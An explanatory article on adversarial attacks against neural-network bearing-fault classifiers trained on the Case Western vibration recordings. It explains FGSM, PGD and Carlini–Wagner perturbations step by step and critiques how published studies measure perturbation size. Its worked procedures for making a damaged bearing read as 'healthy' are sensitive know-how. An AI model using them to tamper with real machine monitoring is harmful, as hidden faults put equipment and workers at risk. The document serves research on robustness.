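# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that diagnose machine faults from vibration

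## How does a neural network diagnose a machine from its vibration?

Rotating machines vibrate, and the vibration changes as their parts wear. Maintenance engineers have long used these changes to find a failing bearing or gear before it breaks. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly used neural networks for this, which take a short stretch of the vibration signal and output a diagnosis such as "healthy" or "damaged inner race". In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Bearing Fault Diagnostics*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 180 papers, of which about 80 were deep-learning papers. An adversarial attack on such a network is a small change to the signal, calculated to make the diagnosis wrong. Most experiments with these attacks concern bearings, and most of those use the same public set of recordings.

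### What a damaged bearing does

A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. Its outer ring stays still in the machine's housing, and its inner ring fits tightly on the shaft and turns with it. Between the rings, a row of balls rolls along a groove in each ring (the outer race and the inner race), and a cage keeps the balls apart. According to the surveys of induction motors that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite, bearings account for 30% to 40% of all failures.

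Suppose a small pit forms in the outer race of a ball bearing. Each ball that rolls over the pit strikes its edge. *An Overview of Bearing Vibration Analysis*, a technical paper by Lacey from the bearing maker Schaeffler, explains that the impact makes the ring vibrate at its natural frequency, often several kilohertz, and that this vibration dies away until the next ball restarts it. The result is a series of short bursts at a nearly constant rate.

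The pattern depends on where the pit is. An outer-race pit doesn't move, so its bursts all have about the same height. An inner-race pit turns with the shaft, moving in and out of the part of the bearing that carries the load, so its bursts grow and shrink once per turn. These bursts are also weaker when they reach the housing, because they first have to cross a ball, an oil film and the outer ring. A pit on a ball can strike both races each time the ball spins, but it may miss them if it lies to the side, and Lacey notes that such a fault can be hard to detect.

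An accelerometer on the housing measures all this as acceleration, many thousands of times a second, and outputs a long list of numbers. The recording also picks up vibration from other parts of the machine, such as gears, belts and the motor, and the housing alters the bursts on their way to the sensor.

The rate of the bursts follows from the bearing's geometry. For Z balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, with contact angle α and a shaft turning f times a second, Lacey gives:

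- outer-race impacts per second = (Z/2) × f × (1 − (d/D) cos α)
- inner-race impacts per second = (Z/2) × f × (1 + (d/D) cos α)

The inner race has a higher impact rate because it turns under the balls and meets more of them. As a rule of thumb, the outer race gets 0.4 impacts per ball per shaft turn and the inner race gets 0.6. The formulas assume pure rolling, but real balls slide a little, which shifts the rates slightly.

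For the drive-end bearing in the public recordings, *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) gives 3.585 impacts per shaft turn for an outer-race fault, 5.415 for an inner-race fault and 4.714 for a ball fault. The first two add up to 9, as they should for a bearing with nine balls. The ball figure includes two impacts per spin of the ball, one on each race.

The length of a network's input determines how much of the vibration it has to work with. The input, called a window, is a fixed-length stretch of samples, usually 2,048. At 1,750 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 29.2 times a second. If the accelerometer takes 12,000 samples a second (12 kHz), a 2,048-sample window lasts 0.17 seconds and holds about five turns and 18 outer-race impacts, one about every 115 samples. At 48 kHz, the same number of samples lasts a quarter as long.

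| Window, at 1,750 rpm | Duration | Shaft turns | Outer-race impacts | Inner-race impacts | Ball impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 samples at 12 kHz | 0.171 s | 5.0 | 17.8 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| 2,048 samples at 48 kHz | 0.043 s | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,024 samples at 48 kHz | 0.021 s | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

So two studies that both report "2,048-sample windows" may be giving their networks quite different amounts of evidence. Some researchers choose the length deliberately. *Bearing fault diagnosis based on multi-scale spectral images and convolutional neural network* (2025) sets it so that every window covers five turns. Ding and Jia (2026) also deliberately chose the length in the last row of the table, in *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*. When they added heavy noise, their network made 89 errors, and 41 of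 them mistook one size of outer-race fault for a ball fault. They put this down partly to the window being too short to separate the two impact rates cleanly.

### The Case Western recordings

The recordings come from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and are known as the CWRU dataset. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes the test stand, in which a 2-horsepower electric motor drives a dynamometer, a device that puts an adjustable load on the shaft. The experimenters used electrical sparks to machine a single pit, 0.007 to 0.040 inches in diameter, into the inner race, the outer race or a ball of a good bearing. They then put the bearing back into the motor and recorded its vibration with accelerometers on the housing, one at the drive end and one at the fan end. They repeated this at loads from 0 to 3 horsepower. The university's *Bearing Data Center* lists motor speeds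 that fall from 1,797 to 1,720 revolutions per minute over that range. The experimenters sampled at 12 kHz, and for drive-end faults also at 48 kHz.

An outer-race pit does not move, so its position relative to the load matters, and the experimenters tried 3, 6 and 12 o'clock. Case Western Reserve University's table of recordings puts 6 o'clock at the centre of the loaded part and 3 o'clock at right angles to it, but *Apparatus & Procedures* reverses the two. The table is probably right, since a horizontal shaft presses down on the bottom of its bearings. For the 0.014-inch outer-race pit, the table lists recordings at 6 o'clock only.

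Healthy bearings have only four recordings, one per load. According to *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024), these are sampled at 48 kHz, so a study that works at 12 kHz has to resample them before comparing them with its other recordings.

Researchers build their own classification tasks from this data. The most common has ten classes, one for healthy bearings and one for each combination of the three fault positions and three fault diameters (0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches). A simpler version has four classes (healthy, ball, inner race and outer race). *CS-SHAP* (2025) uses these four classes with 0.007-inch faults only, while other studies pool several diameters. The Kolmogorov-Arnold study has six classes because it splits outer-race faults by clock position and ignores diameter.

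The labelling affects what counts as a wrong diagnosis. If an attack makes the network diagnose a 0.007-inch inner-race fault as a 0.014-inch one, it succeeds under the ten-class labelling but not under the four-class labelling, where both faults have the same label. A mechanic would replace the same bearing either way. With classes of equal size, random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 25% with four.

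### From one window to a diagnosis

The first step is to cut the recordings into windows, which may overlap. A recording of 60,000 samples gives 57,953 windows of 2,048 samples if each window starts one sample after the one before.

The next step scales each window's values before they enter the network. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Chen and Yan, 2021) scales them to the range 0 to 1. Ding and Jia instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which centres the values but sets no hard limits. After either kind of scaling, the values are no longer in units of acceleration, so the scaling factors are needed to work out how hard someone would have to shake the machine to change a scaled sample by 0.05.

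The scaled window then goes into the network. *A New Deep Learning Model for Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced WDCNN, the network that appears most often in this literature. It is a one-dimensional convolutional network with unusually wide filters in its first layer. A filter is a short row of weights that slides along the signal. At each stop the network multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the signal resembles the filter's shape. Each first-layer filter in WDCNN covers 64 samples, or about 5 milliseconds at 12 kHz, and moves 16 samples at a time. Sixteen of these filters turn the window into 16 rows of 128 numbers. Four more convolutional layers follow, with filters three values wide. After each of the five layers, a pooling step keeps the larger of every two neighbouring numbers.

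Zhang, Peng and colleagues made the first filters wide because high-frequency noise easily disrupts very narrow ones, and because a network made only of narrow filters would have to be impractically deep to span 2,048 samples. In their network, each number that reaches the final layers depends on roughly 1,500 input samples. That is more than three shaft turns, and their design rule required at least one.

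WDCNN also contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network by the mean and variance of a batch of windows. Input scaling is a separate step that rescales the signal before it enters the network. Chen and Yan call both "normalization", so it takes some care to tell which one a result is about.

Recurrent networks are an alternative to convolutional networks. The usual example is the bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which processes the window step by step in both directions and keeps a running summary of what it has processed.

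Whatever the design, the last layer outputs one score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the diagnosis. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a four-class network gives a window the logits 1 for healthy, 0 for ball, 4 for inner race and 2 for outer race, the probabilities are about 4%, 2%, 83% and 11%.

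During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, which for a single window is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.83, or about 0.19, if the bearing has an inner-race fault, and −ln 0.11, or about 2.2, if the fault is in the outer race. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer finds this direction by calculating the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a slight change in each weight.

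This works extremely well on CWRU, an easy test where near-perfect scores are ordinary. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained WDCNN on 19,800 windows and reached 100% accuracy, with each diagnosis taking about 0.7 milliseconds. Chen and Yan trained six networks, including WDCNN and a BiLSTM, and the worst classified 99.43% of its test windows correctly.

Random noise does little harm. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained WDCNN on clean recordings and tested it on windows with added noise. Accuracy stayed above 99% as long as the signal-to-noise ratio was over 4 decibels, meaning that the signal had more than two and a half times the power of the noise. The strongest noise in their tests, at −4 decibels, had two and a half times the power of the signal. At that level, a WDCNN that Ding and Jia had trained with added noise still got about 91% right.

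### Adversarial examples

A network that tolerates random noise can still fail under a small disturbance chosen by an attacker. Random noise pushes some samples in a direction that hurts the diagnosis and others in a direction that helps it, so much of the effect cancels. An attacker can choose the direction for every sample. The gradient calculation used to train the network also gives the change in loss with respect to each input sample, so the attacker can keep the weights fixed and alter the window to increase the loss. The two usual methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), both do this. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by a small, deliberately computed perturbation so that the network misclassifies it.

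Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the network under attack, called the victim network. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights, but authors disagree about what else the attacker can learn. Chen and Yan assume the attacker can still observe the victim network's outputs. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, assumes the attacker has no information about the network. The attacker instead builds a substitute and computes the perturbation on that, hoping it will also fool the victim network. He calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when the attacker knows which measurements go into the classifier but not what kind of classifier it is.

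Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong diagnosis, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a specific wrong diagnosis the attacker chose beforehand. The obvious choice is "healthy" when the bearing is damaged, or a fault when there is none.

The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced FGSM, which needs only one gradient step, and used it to fool the image classifier GoogLeNet. By 2018 Carlini and Wagner had extended such attacks to sound. They altered recordings so that a speech-to-text system transcribed phrases they had chosen, though the recordings sounded almost unchanged.

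Specht, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Generation of adversarial examples to prevent misclassification*, studied neural networks that monitor production systems for failures. They worried that an attacker could tamper with the physical process while the network kept reporting normal operation. They generated adversarial examples from data such as process measurements and retrained the network on them, which raised the share of adversarial examples it classified correctly from 20% to 82%.

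A little later, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi attacked bearing-fault classifiers built on the CWRU recordings. He perturbed twelve summary statistics computed from each tenth of a second of signal, such as its peak value and average power, rather than the vibration samples. Chen and Yan, who wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet studied adversarial attacks on vibration signals, perturbed the samples themselves. They ran both FGSM and PGD, untargeted and targeted, against all six of their networks with full access to the weights.

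## How is the perturbation computed from the network's gradient?

Suppose an attacker has a copy of the victim network and one window of vibration data from a bearing with an inner-race fault, which the network diagnoses correctly. The attacker wants the network to assign the window to any wrong class. The loss is J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the window and y is the true class. The attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise J, whereas training changes θ to lower it.

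Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input samples. For a 2,048-sample window, the result is 2,048 numbers, one per sample, written ∇ₓJ. If one of them is 0.3, raising the corresponding sample by a small amount h raises the loss by about 0.3h. If it is negative, lowering the sample raises the loss.

The four-class window from the previous section has logits of 1 for healthy, 0 for ball, 4 for inner race (the true class) and 2 for outer race. For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. The derivatives here are 0.04, 0.02, −0.17 and 0.11, so the loss rises if the inner-race logit falls or any of the others rises. Outer race, the runner-up, accounts for about two thirds of the positive total, so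 the gradient favours it over the other wrong classes even though an untargeted attack doesn't specify one. Backpropagation then uses these four derivatives to compute the gradient with respect to the samples.

The formula needs a label y, but an attacker may not know the bearing's real condition. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) instead used the network's predicted label, which matches the true label whenever the network is right.

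### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the FGSM perturbation δ as:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker then gives the network x + δ. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one sample. If three samples have gradients of 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001 and ε is 0.05, they change by +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05.

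The attack moves the third sample as far as the first, though the third matters 300 times less, because the budget limits each sample separately. Moving one sample less doesn't let another move further. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each sample's gradient times its change. Each term is largest when the sample moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient, and the total rise is then ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. As long as the loss changes linearly, no other perturbation within the budget raises it more.

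If the attacker instead had to keep the perturbation's total energy small, the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient, with most of its energy in the samples where the gradient is largest. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant of this kind, the fast gradient value method.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear score shows how such small changes can overturn a diagnosis. Let the score be the sum of each sample times a weight, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + and so on up to n samples. Adding ε × sign(w) to the window shifts the score by

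ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

because every product is positive. Now let random noise of the same size move each sample by +ε or −ε at the toss of a coin. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

ε × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With 2,048 samples, every |w| equal to 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the first expression gives 0.05 × 20.48, or about 1.02, and the second gives 0.05 × 0.01 × 45.25, or about 0.023. The ratio is about 45, the square root of 2,048, even though both perturbations have the same energy. A test with random noise is therefore a very poor guide to the effect of a chosen perturbation of equal strength.

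| Samples in the window | Shift from gradient-sign perturbation | Typical shift from random ±ε noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0.128 | 0.008 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 0.512 | 0.016 | 32 |
| 2,048 | 1.024 | 0.023 | 45 |

In the example window, the inner-race logit is 2 higher than the outer-race logit. If this difference were linear in the samples with these weights, an ε of 0.05 would halve it and an ε of about 0.1 would reduce it to zero. Random noise would have to move each sample by about 4.4 to typically change the difference by 2, more than four times the range of a window scaled from 0 to 1.

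The factor of 45 is an upper limit, reached only if every sample carries the same weight. If the score depended equally on 100 samples around the impacts and ignored the rest, the factor would be 10. The effect of length also depends on the weights not shrinking as windows grow. Still, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found results consistent with this effect when they attacked a convolutional network on 85 public time-series datasets. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and the dataset with the shortest series, 24 points long, was the second hardest.

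For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixels running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, and researchers disagree about how much the linear account explains. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common layers behave linearly enough for it to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in networks built from linear pieces, an input and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network bent more along the FGSM direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found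 that the logit of the new class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if the slope changes often but only slightly. Either way, the gradient at the original window predicts the network's output well for small perturbations and less well for larger ones.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent deals with this by recomputing the gradient as it goes. The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, and then proceeds as follows:

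1. Start from the original window x, or from x plus random noise within ±ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, partly altered window.
3. Move every sample by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: if a sample now differs from its original value by more than ε, return it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are done.

In one line, with x₀ as the starting window and Proj for the projection:

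xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a sample that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.55 after five steps if its gradient stays positive, and the projection then holds it there. If the gradient turns negative at the eighth step because the other samples have changed, the sample moves back to 0.54. FGSM would have moved it to 0.55 in one step, using only the gradient at the original window.

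The steps must be long enough in total to reach the edge of the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on images of digits, and 7 steps of 2 for a budget of 8 on colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255. *SCS-JPGD* (2025), a study of CWRU classifiers, uses a budget of 0.009 and a step of 0.001, so it needs at least nine steps to reach the edge.

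The random start lets the attacker run the search several times and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each dataset, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find anything much better than PGD does. More steps and restarts can still make the attack stronger. A digit classifier they had trained to resist attacks kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. An accuracy "under PGD" therefore means little without the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

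The version that starts from the original window is also called the basic iterative method, a name from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016). In tests by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, with ε set to 0.1, it reduced accuracy by 57% on average, against 43% for FGSM. It takes more computing time because every step needs its own pass of backpropagation, while FGSM needs only one. Neither method guarantees a wrong diagnosis, as Kurakin and colleagues note.

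### Two clipping rules that papers confuse

The projection in step 4 keeps each sample within ε of its original value. A separate rule keeps each sample inside the range of values the network accepts, such as 0 to 1 for a scaled window. Both amount to clipping, and authors often write "clip" for either. Kurakin and colleagues combine them in one formula for images. For a window scaled from 0 to 1, with xᵢ as a sample's original value and x′ᵢ as its altered value, it becomes:

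new value = min{1, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}

With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, a sample at 0.50 can rise to at most 0.55, while a sample at 0.98 can rise only to 1, the top of the input range.

Leaving out the input-range limit usually does little harm. Windows scaled by mean and standard deviation, as in Ding and Jia's work, have no fixed input range, and *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package of standard attacks, lists the limit as an option for FGSM. Leaving out the budget is much more serious in a method with many steps, because only the input range then keeps the total change from reaching the step size times the number of steps. For example, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a sample from 0.50 to 0.90, a change eight times a budget of 0.05.

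Chen and Yan's equation for PGD clips values to the input range, between 0 and 1, but doesn't include the budget ε, and they give no step size or number of steps. Their measurements suggest that the budget was also missing from the experiments, or that it was larger for PGD than for FGSM. They report the base-10 logarithm of signal energy divided by perturbation energy, averaged over segments of the signal. For their untargeted attacks on WDCNN, this is 1.72 under FGSM and 0.73 under PGD, so the signal had about 52 times the energy of the FGSM perturbation but only 5 times that of the PGD one. FGSM moves practically every sample by the full ε, so no perturbation within the same ε can have noticeably more energy. PGD's had roughly ten times more, and the other five networks show a similar gap. Chen and Yan therefore did not compare the two methods at equal budget.

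The name "projected gradient descent" also covers different procedures. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper uses it for a search that clips to the input range and has no perturbation budget. In *SCS-JPGD*, the background section describes a projection that keeps the window inside the input space, the paper's own method projects onto the ε range, and the training algorithm uses the many-step attack's name for a one-step formula identical to FGSM. A reader who wants to reproduce such a result therefore has to check the code or the measured perturbation.

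### What convolutional and recurrent layers change

The formulas are the same for every network, but backpropagation from the loss to the samples depends on the layers. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each sample, while in a one-dimensional convolutional layer each sample's gradient is a sum over all the filter positions that cover it. WDCNN's first layer has 16 filters, each four times as wide as its stride, so a sample away from the ends of the window is covered by four positions of each filter and affects 64 of the layer's outputs. Its gradient is the sum of 64 terms, each a filter weight times the derivative of the loss with respect to the corresponding output.

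*SCS-JPGD* works in the forward direction, from the perturbation to the filter outputs. A perturbation changes each output by the sum of each sample's change times its filter weight, which is the linear calculation above on a small scale. For one 64-sample filter with equal weights, a perturbation that matches the signs of the weights changes the output eight times as much as random noise does. No perturbation can match all the overlapping filters at once, but the gradient gives the compromise that raises the loss fastest.

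Other layers block the gradient along some paths. Many convolutional networks, including WDCNN, use rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero and pass no gradient where they do so. A max-pooling step passes the gradient only to the larger of the two numbers it compares. If every path to a sample is blocked, its gradient is zero and FGSM does not change it. For batch normalisation, the attacker should use the means and variances stored after training, since otherwise the gradient for one window depends on the other windows in its batch.

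A recurrent network feeds its running summary back into itself at every time step, and the chain rule can't be applied directly to a loop. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) unfolds the loop into a chain with one copy of the network per time step, all with the same weights. The gradient is then computed backward along the chain, so an early sample's influence on the loss passes through every later step. A BiLSTM has two such chains, and a sample's gradient is the sum of the gradients from both.

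After unfolding, FGSM works as before, provided that the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous, as vibration samples are. The method was harder to apply to Papernot and colleagues' main example, a classifier of film reviews, because a word can only be replaced by another word.

A single gradient step can still be unreliable when the network is recurrent over many time steps. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a speech-to-text system that computes frequency features from the sound and feeds them to a recurrent network. One gradient-sign step caused some transcription error. When they tried to force a chosen phrase, the loss improved at first and then stalled, and they needed an iterative search that also differentiated through the frequency features. If a fault classifier takes spectra as input, an attacker who wants to alter the vibration signal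 itself must likewise carry the gradient back through the transform.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and raise the loss as far as they can. Optimisation-based attacks reverse the question and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the diagnosis. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖² is the perturbation's energy and f measures how far the attack is from success. They choose the wrong class in advance, and f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds that class's logit, or zero once the chosen class leads. For the example window, with outer race as the chosen class, f starts at 4 − 2 = 2. When it reaches zero, the search has no reason to push the diagnosis further and works only on shrinking the perturbation.

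The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the perturbation has no fixed size budget. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest c that works. To stay within the input range, it writes each sample as (tanh(v) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and optimizes v instead of the sample.

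The choice of f matters because the search balances its gradient against the perturbation's energy. The best of seven candidates gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had mostly used. This problem affects FGSM less because FGSM discards the gradient's size. Other attacks change the loss for other reasons. For example, some compute it partly from the window's frequency content so that the perturbation also works on unseen networks.

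This kind of search takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared the candidates, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per image, although most runs came close to their final result within 1,000 steps. But the search estimates how much perturbation is needed to cause a wrong diagnosis, and it tests defences more strictly. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

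*Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) applies the Carlini–Wagner attack to sensor data from a bridge and a test structure. The closest published calculation for bearings has a harmless purpose. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues, 2026) uses it to produce borderline windows, which are rare because classifiers are usually confident. The method alters CWRU windows of 256 samples until a fixed group of ten networks gives each one a 25%, 50% or 75% probability of being faulty. The objective has the same two parts, a term for the probability and a penalty on the squared change, and the signal is clipped only to the valid amplitude range. The networks diagnose a faulty window as healthy once its fault probability has been lowered to 25%.

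At each setting, the search came within 5 percentage points of the requested probability for all 500 windows, using at most 300 steps per window. It took about 14 to 26 seconds per window on a data-centre graphics processor. The average change per sample was 0.056 to 0.067, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the original windows.

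## What changes when the attack moves from images and audio to vibration?

FGSM and PGD need only numerical input and a differentiable network, so they work on a vibration window just as they do on a photograph. Attackers keep changes to photographs and speech small so that people won't see or hear them. That reason doesn't apply as easily to vibration, because nobody diagnoses a bearing by reading 2,048 raw samples. Researchers have therefore proposed several other definitions of "small".

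### What the limit on the perturbation is for

In image recognition, the limit on perturbation size keeps people from noticing the change and keeps the right answer fixed, because if a person still sees a cat, a network that outputs "dog" is wrong. In fault diagnosis, the right answer depends on the machine's physical condition. A pitted inner race stays pitted however much someone alters the recording, so "healthy" is a misdiagnosis at any perturbation size. A limit still matters for judging the network, because if the perturbation completely hides the bursts, no method could find the fault in that window, and the error is not specific to neural networks.

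Chen and Yan argue that people can't easily extract the crucial information in a vibration signal by ear, so the distortion measures for images and audio don't apply. In *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, which concerns engineering structures rather than bearings, Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021) similarly think a person would be unlikely to identify damage from the raw signals alone. But they expect a trained engineer to spot a large change in a frequency response function, a plot of how strongly a structure responds at each frequency, because it shows the structure's natural frequencies and damping.

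People notice changes in some plotted curves. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compare altering one point of a time series to altering a whole line of pixels in an image. They also show that FGSM can add abrupt steps that look like a square wave. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) observe that standard attacks leave visible artefacts, and cite an earlier detector that recognised FGSM and its iterative version with up to 97% accuracy. Their data, from a public archive, include hand movements and electricity use, which give much smoother curves than a bearing does.

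A vibration window is already a jagged trace, so a perturbation is harder to see in it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, scaled each window to the range −1 to 1, attacked it with a budget of 0.1, and found no visible difference between the waveforms plotted before and after. *SCS-JPGD* also sets the standard that people can barely tell the altered signals from the originals by eye. This is a weak standard, since an engineer wouldn't normally check a bearing by looking at the waveform.

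An engineer would probably examine the signal's spectrum, which can reveal the attack. In one example from Lee, Kim and colleagues, FGSM and PGD made a network diagnose an inner-race fault as healthy, but the altered signals lacked the frequency peaks of a healthy bearing. A small perturbation may even hinder an attacker who also wants to hide the fault from people, because it leaves most of the fault's pattern in place.

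Automatic alarms are a further obstacle for an attacker. *A Multimodal Lightweight Transformer for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists peak detection, root mean square (RMS) and kurtosis among the traditional first indicators of a fault. RMS, the square root of the average squared sample, measures the overall strength of the vibration. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, tall spikes. It is 3 for Gaussian noise and rises when a damaged bearing produces sharp impacts.

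### Energy as the attacker's cost

Chen and Yan base their measure on effort instead of perception. They list four ways in which noise could enter a diagnosis system: the machine's own movement, its electrical circuits, malware that changes the data, and a physical attack that applies a force to the sensors. They then treat the cost of an attack as the external energy exerted on the source of the vibration. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared samples, and their measure is:

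Cost = mean over segments of log₁₀( Σ x(k)² / Σ n(k)² )

Here x(k) are the samples of the original signal, n(k) are the samples of the perturbation, and each sum runs over one segment. If the signal has 100 times the energy of the perturbation in every segment, the Cost is 2.

The name "Cost" is misleading because the perturbation's energy is in the denominator, so a higher Cost means a smaller perturbation and less effort for the attacker. Multiplying the Cost by 10 gives a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, averaged over segments. Chen and Yan had set aside the signal-to-noise ratio as unsuited to vibration, but they use the same calculation and change only its interpretation, from how perceptible a perturbation is to how much energy it takes.

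The averaging gives a quiet segment as much weight as a loud one. Suppose a signal has energy 100 in one segment, during a burst, and 1 in the next, while the perturbation has energy 1 in both. The base-10 logarithms of the energy ratios are 2 and 0, so the Cost, their average, is 1, or 10 dB. Pooling the segments would give a ratio of 101 to 2, or about 17 dB. Bearing faults produce this alternation of bursts and quiet, so the result depends on the segment length, which Chen and Yan don't give.

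The table converts their figures for untargeted attacks. The percentage is the perturbation's RMS as a share of the signal's RMS.

| Victim network | FGSM: Cost | FGSM: decibels | FGSM: share of signal amplitude | PGD: Cost | PGD: decibels | PGD: share of signal amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 1.72 | 17.2 | 14% | 0.73 | 7.3 | 43% |
| LeNet | 1.72 | 17.2 | 14% | 0.66 | 6.6 | 47% |
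| Residual network | 1.72 | 17.2 | 14% | 0.61 | 6.1 | 50% |
| AlexNet | 1.55 | 15.5 | 17% | 0.83 | 8.3 | 38% |
| CNN1d | 1.72 | 17.2 | 14% | 0.69 | 6.9 | 45% |
| BiLSTM | 1.93 | 19.3 | 11% | 0.88 | 8.8 | 36% |

The FGSM perturbation is the same size for four of the networks, as expected when ε is equal. It differs for AlexNet and the BiLSTM, which suggests that ε or the test windows differed. The PGD perturbations are between a third and a half of the signal's amplitude, which is large for a perturbation that is meant to be small.

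Energy is a sensible measure of effort for an attacker who has to shake the machine or the sensor. It means little for malware, which can replace a recording with any numbers for the same effort. Even for physical tampering, the formula gives a ratio of scaled values rather than the force needed.

### How input scaling changes the size of a perturbation

Raw vibration swings around zero, but after Chen and Yan scale it to the range 0 to 1, it swings around a positive value, often near the middle of the range. A sum of squared samples then includes this offset, which comes from the scaling and is unrelated to how hard the machine shakes.

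The effect can be large. For example, a scaled window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average energy per sample of 0.5² + 0.1², or 0.26, and the vibration accounts for only 0.01 of that, about 4%. FGSM's Cost of 1.72 means that the perturbation has 1/52 of the total energy, or about 0.005 per sample. This is half the energy of the vibration, so the ratio drops from 17.2 dB to about 3 dB when measured against the vibration alone. For PGD, it drops from 7.3 dB to about −7 dB, which means the perturbation has nearly five times the energy of the vibration.

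These numbers are illustrative because Chen and Yan don't state ε or whether their energies include the offset. In the example window, a Cost of 1.72 corresponds to an ε of about 0.07 if the energies include the offset, which would make the PGD perturbation more than twice as large as the vibration meant to conceal it. If the energies exclude the offset, ε is about 0.014.

Lee, Kim and colleagues scale each window to the range −1 to 1 using its own minimum and maximum. This removes most of the offset, but the tallest spike in the window then determines the size of everything else. In a window that is symmetric around zero, the peak becomes 1 and the RMS becomes 1 divided by the crest factor (the ratio of peak to RMS). Their budget of 0.1 limits the perturbation's RMS to 0.1.

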